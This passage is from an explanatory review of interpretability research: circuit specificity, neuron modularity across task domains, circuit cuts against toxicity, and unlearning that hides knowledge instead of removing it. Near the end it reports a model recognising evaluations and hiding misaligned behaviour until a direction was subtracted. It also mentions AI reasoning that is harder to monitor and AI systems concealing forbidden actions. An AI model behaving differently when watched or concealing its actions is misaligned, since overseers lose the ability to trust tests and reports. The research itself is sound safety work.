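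The large circuits also cause a problem for the control, which is supposed to contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, so a control from outside the circuit can't include any. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the difference between ablating MLP blocks and ablating heads. This problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't use the control.

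Smaller circuits were not generally more specific. For most circuits made of the top 5% of components, ablation still harmed other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. At 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but circuits of this size have only a few components.

The measured overlap between tasks also depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap more than the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching find for the same task. One likely reason is that EAP-IG favours MLP blocks on every task, which makes its circuits more similar to each other and less similar to those from relevance patching.

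### Neurons that are specific but rarely recur

The neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Ablating a task's neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, and the circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the two ARC sets. But very few neurons recurred across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, but the average task circuit contained only 2,242.

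The IOI results may explain why, since ablating the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts had no effect on accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from recurring units can therefore miss the part of the computation that produces the answer.

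Switching from neurons to features did not solve the problem. Average reuse in Gemma-2-2B rose from 9.4% to 17.3%, mostly because of the addition task, but reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap was about the same for features and neurons (28.3% and 29.7% of the intact model's accuracy). However, the feature circuits contained only about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

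### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Six tasks are too few to show whether related tasks share more neurons than unrelated ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda, covers 46. It builds on work by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), who compared formal language tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They found some separation between the two. Han and colleagues point out that the functional category combines several abilities that use different networks in the human brain, so they divided their tasks into four domains:

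- language, such as making a verb agree with its subject
- formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code
- physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats
- social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition

The experiments used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each prompt was paired with a counterfactual prompt that had a different correct answer. Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate like EAP, scored every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt. The top 0.1% formed the task's circuit, which contained between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

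The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Because all circuits within a model are the same size, two tasks share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Random sets would have an overlap of about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, though even tasks in the same domain use mostly different neurons.

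In the ablation experiment, the researchers ablated the neurons found for one task and tested the model on another. They replaced the activation of each of these neurons with its value on the second task's counterfactual prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
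|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because its 20 tasks make up about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant in the ablation experiment (p = 0.074), although its neurons overlapped significantly more within the domain.

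The experiment never tested a task after ablating that task's own neurons, so it provides evidence of shared resources within each domain but doesn't measure how specific a circuit is to one task. Some of the tasks are also close variants. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic problems, and several differ only in whether they use digits or words.

In one informal example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how heat affects a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of its language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

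### Reasoning or shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could explain why they use the same neurons. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity alone. They compared each grouping with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
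|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap matched the domains much better than any measure of prompt similarity did. Being in the same domain still predicted higher overlap in regressions that controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations when sentence embeddings were the control, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the overlap.

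These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Attribution patching scored the neurons immediately before the answer, so some may simply promote a type of answer, such as a number. That would connect arithmetic with many of the code tasks even if the model solved them differently. Format could also matter, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. A stronger control would give tasks from different domains the same format and the same possible answers.

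Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, where the pattern should also appear if the datasets alone produced it. GPT-2 answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but 3% to 9% in the other domains, because it tended to give the same answer to both. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

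This makes it unlikely that the datasets would produce the same pattern regardless of the model. However, GPT-2 small has 200 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the other models, so its comprehension of the prompts is also worse. If its answer hardly changes between the two prompts in a pair, attribution patching has little to measure. A model with good comprehension of the prompts that still failed at the reasoning would be a better comparison.

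### The comparison with the brain

The four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, and Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. They assigned tasks to networks using earlier neuroscience rather than recording brain activity, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly in people. The study therefore supports a similarity in how tasks group together, but doesn't show that the models and the brain solve them in the same way.

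Another difference is that the brain's networks occupy different regions, whereas the models' neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and later layers. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers.

One theory of why specialisation develops is that the brain saves energy by activating only a few neurons for each task. Transformers also specialise, but their training doesn't penalise them for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for this kind of specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep computations from interfering with each other. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

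### Whether the two studies conflict

Li and Subramani report that circuits are not specific to tasks, while Han and colleagues report a modular organisation. Most of the disagreement comes from the units they studied. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. If two tasks each depend on a separate set of 100, their neuron circuits don't overlap in that block. But in a circuit made of components, both tasks need the whole block, and ablating it harms both. Han and colleagues studied only neurons, and Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits were specific to tasks.

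The damage to other tasks also depends on how many neurons are ablated. In Gemma-2-2B, the average neuron circuit contained about 0.9% of the model's MLP neurons. Addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was ablated, far more than the cross-domain loss in Han and colleagues' study. Han and colleagues also found more damage across domains when they ablated more neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

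| Neurons ablated | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring neurons seem to be the most specialised. Consistent with this, Li and Subramani found that the specificity gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they used the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%.

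The replacement value affects how much performance drops more than which tasks are affected. When Han and colleagues ablated formal-reasoning neurons in the same Qwen model, other formal tasks lost 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. Tasks in other domains lost 2.7, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The losses were concentrated in formal tasks every time, but most of the 32.9-point loss came from counterfactual signals that favoured the wrong answer. With zeros, the model could still do most of the formal tasks it could do before, so it doesn't depend heavily on these neurons even though they are specific to formal reasoning.

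The choice of tasks explains less. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are multiple-choice, which raises the overlap between those three, but EAP-IG's component circuits also overlapped substantially between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. Model size could also matter, because nobody has run the component test on models as large as the ones Han and colleagues studied.

### Choosing between components and neurons

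Neither unit gives a circuit that is both stable across prompts and specific to one task. Neurons would be the more attractive choice if each had a clear role, and several researchers argued in late 2026 that most do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are understandable building blocks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported this with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

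If these results hold up, they strengthen the case for treating shared neurons as evidence of a shared function. But they don't make neuron circuits more consistent, and may help explain why the circuits vary. One neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study adds the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. If other neurons are also tied to particular words, IOI prompts with different names will use different neurons even when the model follows the same steps. A neuron circuit would then need to describe the kind of neuron that fills each role rather than list particular neurons.

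The number of neurons is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

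Han and colleagues' circuits contain fewer than 2,000 neurons in models about the size of the largest Gemma 3. Their method looks for neurons that distinguish a prompt from its counterfactual, so it leaves out neurons that do the same work on both, such as processing the text they share. The separation they found therefore applies to the neurons that affect which of two answers the model gives. Tasks in different domains may share many of the other neurons.

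## Can a behaviour be removed by removing its circuit?

If a behaviour has its own circuit, cutting that circuit should remove the behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact. Targeted removal is therefore a practical test of modularity, and a stricter one than most ablation experiments because the edited model has to remain usable.

In *Circuit Breaking*, an early demonstration, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic language. They looked for a cut through the circuit rather than the whole circuit. A cut can be much smaller because it needs only enough edges to block the routes from input to output, whereas a sufficient circuit needs every link along them.

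### Training the cut

The graph in this study has 11,611 edges, because it gives each attention head one input instead of separate query, key and value inputs. Every edge has a trainable mask, as in the later Edge Pruning method. Edge Pruning removes as many edges as possible while preserving a behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to remove as few as possible while destroying one, so they minimised

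loss on ordinary text − α × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (penalty for removing edges).

Because of the minus sign, the search favours masks that make toxic text harder to predict. For ordinary text, the researchers used 10,000 samples of web pages. For toxic text, they used 4chan posts that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. Training begins with the intact model, with all masks set to 1. Because λ grows over time, the search first finds a set of cuts that works and then restores the edges it doesn't need to cut.

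The search cut 12 edges when it used zeros as the ablated values, and 84 when it used means and a slightly smaller α. Li and colleagues compared these cuts with three ways of changing the model's weights. Joint fine-tuning trains the weights on the first two terms of the objective, and gradient ascent only raises the loss on toxic text. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

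| Model | Toxicity of output | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
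| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.34 | 15.29 | 18.42 |

Cutting 12 edges reduced the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.458 to 0.328, according to the paper's text (its table gives the first figure as 0.453). On the prompts that had produced the most toxic output, toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.016, so the model remained almost as coherent as before.

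Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text that follows a toxic passage. The loss on that text rose from 4.62 to 7.40, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell about 16-fold. Testing on ordinary text alone did not reveal this damage. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to predict text poorly after toxic language, whether or not that text is toxic.

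After the cuts, the models wrote less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before. The paper defines removal as raising the loss on the unwanted text above a threshold, yet 12 cuts raised that loss by only 0.07 and 84 cuts lowered it. The average loss may understate the effect, because most words in an offensive comment are ordinary and could hide a large change on a few others. Still, task arithmetic raised the loss more than the 12 cuts did, which contradicts the paper's statement that the cuts beat it on every measure.

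Li and colleagues got a cleaner result with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They wanted it to stop recognising one digit, such as 3, and gave the search 30 examples. They paired the digits and gave each pair a shared output, so that the search couldn't succeed just by cutting every edge into the output for "3". Removing 400 of about 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

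They argue that cutting edges has two advantages over fine-tuning. A mask over GPT-2's 11,611 edges has less capacity to memorise the bad examples than the model's millions of weights, and cutting a few edges preserves most of the existing mechanisms. Both arguments are reasonable, but they did not test either directly.

### A deficit that appears in one answer

Researchers can also start with a particular deficit and look for a removal that produces it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) does this with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in fragments with broken grammar, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If grammar and meaning had separate circuits in a language model, removing one circuit should produce one pattern without the other.

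The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Clinicians had already collected answers to the same requests from people with and without aphasia. A classifier trained on those transcripts, and on samples of garbled machine output, estimated how closely an answer matched the target type. The search then had three steps:

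1. Zero each attention head alone and rank the heads by the classifier's score for the resulting answer.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the score exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that the removal can do without while keeping the score above 0.5.

The result is locally minimal, since restoring any one head brings the score back to 0.5 or below. Across 11 models, two tasks and three targets, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. It succeeded in all 22 cases where the target was aphasia of any kind, in 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and in 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. The failed cases produced garbled text. In one success, removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

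When the researchers tested the Broca and Wernicke removals on the other task and on five new writing prompts, the targeted type of deficit appeared in only 1 of 184 scored answers. The removals still damaged the models, which typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 before. On exam questions about history and general facts, the probability of the right answer typically fell to about 41% of its earlier value.

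A second experiment suggests that the classifier can recognise aphasia outside the two narratives it was trained on. The researchers left the heads intact and steered the models by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream. This direction was the difference between a model's average activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. The classifier found the targeted type of aphasia in 67 of 153 steered answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 answers after head removal in the same models.

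The most likely explanation is that the search scored only one answer to one prompt. With hundreds of heads to choose from, it could find a combination that happened to produce the right sort of text. Tests that restored one removed head at a time support this. If each head contributed a little to grammar, restoring one should have made the speech slightly more normal. But in the median removal, 83% of the heads undid the effect when restored individually. Of the resulting answers, 80% were garbled and only 13% resembled healthy speech.

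The two types also overlapped in the models. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke removals shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and the total number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance. The results in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* support the claim that removing the right heads can make one answer look aphasic, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that language functions can be isolated in discrete circuits.

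### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can tell what they contribute. But the model also uses the same neurons for other facts. Switching off the neuron that adds "John" would affect questions about the Gospels as well as questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

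Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge usually retrain the model instead, a process called unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the retrained models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. For these models, a low score on the letters showed only that they no longer selected the right letter.

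The methods seem to hide answers in two ways. With some methods, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue switches on. The fine-tuned GPT-2 that failed on anything after toxic language may have learned something similar. With other methods, including gradient ascent, the answer emerges in the middle layers, but later layers suppress it.

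Reversing the change can bring the answers back. For two of the methods, 新智元 reports that the right answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions. Removing one direction from the models' activations raised that share to 72% to 84%. These models did fairly well on the stricter test at first, so even that test can miss remaining knowledge. In a few other models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers.

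### What a successful removal has to show

A removal should first be selective, meaning that it impairs the target behaviour without damaging other abilities. Average loss on web text is a lenient test of this, because a model can lose a narrow ability with little change in the average. A better test measures performance on closely related tasks and compares the results with those from removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks often fail that comparison, while neuron circuits do better.

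The effect should also persist when the prompt's wording or format changes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) points out that a slightly different prompt can often still elicit a fact that an edit was supposed to remove. Testing on unseen examples from the same source, as Li and colleagues did with toxic text, only partly checks for this persistence.

Finally, the behaviour should not be available through another route. Self-repair can restore it through components that were inactive on the training prompts, and the information may remain in the model even if nothing currently carries it to the output. Researchers can check for remaining knowledge by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that it cannot infer from them. If the knowledge is gone, learning the first set should not bring back the second. When Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried this in 2024,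 accuracy on the second set returned to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元.

Choosing the right components seems to help with all three requirements. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compares ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain. Some methods choose components mainly by their effect on the output, as most circuit searches do. Others start from an account of the mechanism, such as which components look up a fact, and predict its intermediate steps. Edits to the lookup components held up better across formats, resisted relearning and had fewer side effects. So a circuit can guide a removal, but the components with the largest effect on an answer may not be the ones to edit.

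Anyone with the original weights can also undo a removal that operates only while the model runs, such as the cuts in *Circuit Breaking*. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) instead changes the weights. It separates parameters into simpler parts, edits those associated with a concept such as Harry Potter, and puts the edited parameters back into the model.

### How laboratories judge detailed circuit analysis

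Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had experience in circuit research, since Neel Nanda had proposed attribution patching and Arthur Conmy had led the work on ACDC.

They were disappointed by the field's slow progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still had large approximation errors, and because of self-repair, ablating a component did not clearly show what it does. Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems. The behaviours that mattered most for safety involved large models, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, which existing methods handled poorly.

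Nanda and colleagues now prefer to start with a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, without knowing the circuit. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

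The post describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not call for an end to it. It says researchers should judge such work by its results on useful tasks. By that standard, the evidence from removal is mixed. Steering carried over to new prompts far better than head removal did, but knowledge of the fact-lookup mechanism improved unlearning.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

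One reason is that developers may become less able to detect problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, and methods that inspect its activations can help even without a complete circuit.

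Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about detailed analysis. He thinks the outlook is far better than many had feared, because most neurons can be understood directly. He proposes studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running the experiments at scale. That could make circuit analysis much less laborious, but researchers would still have to show that the resulting explanations help solve problems that simpler methods cannot.
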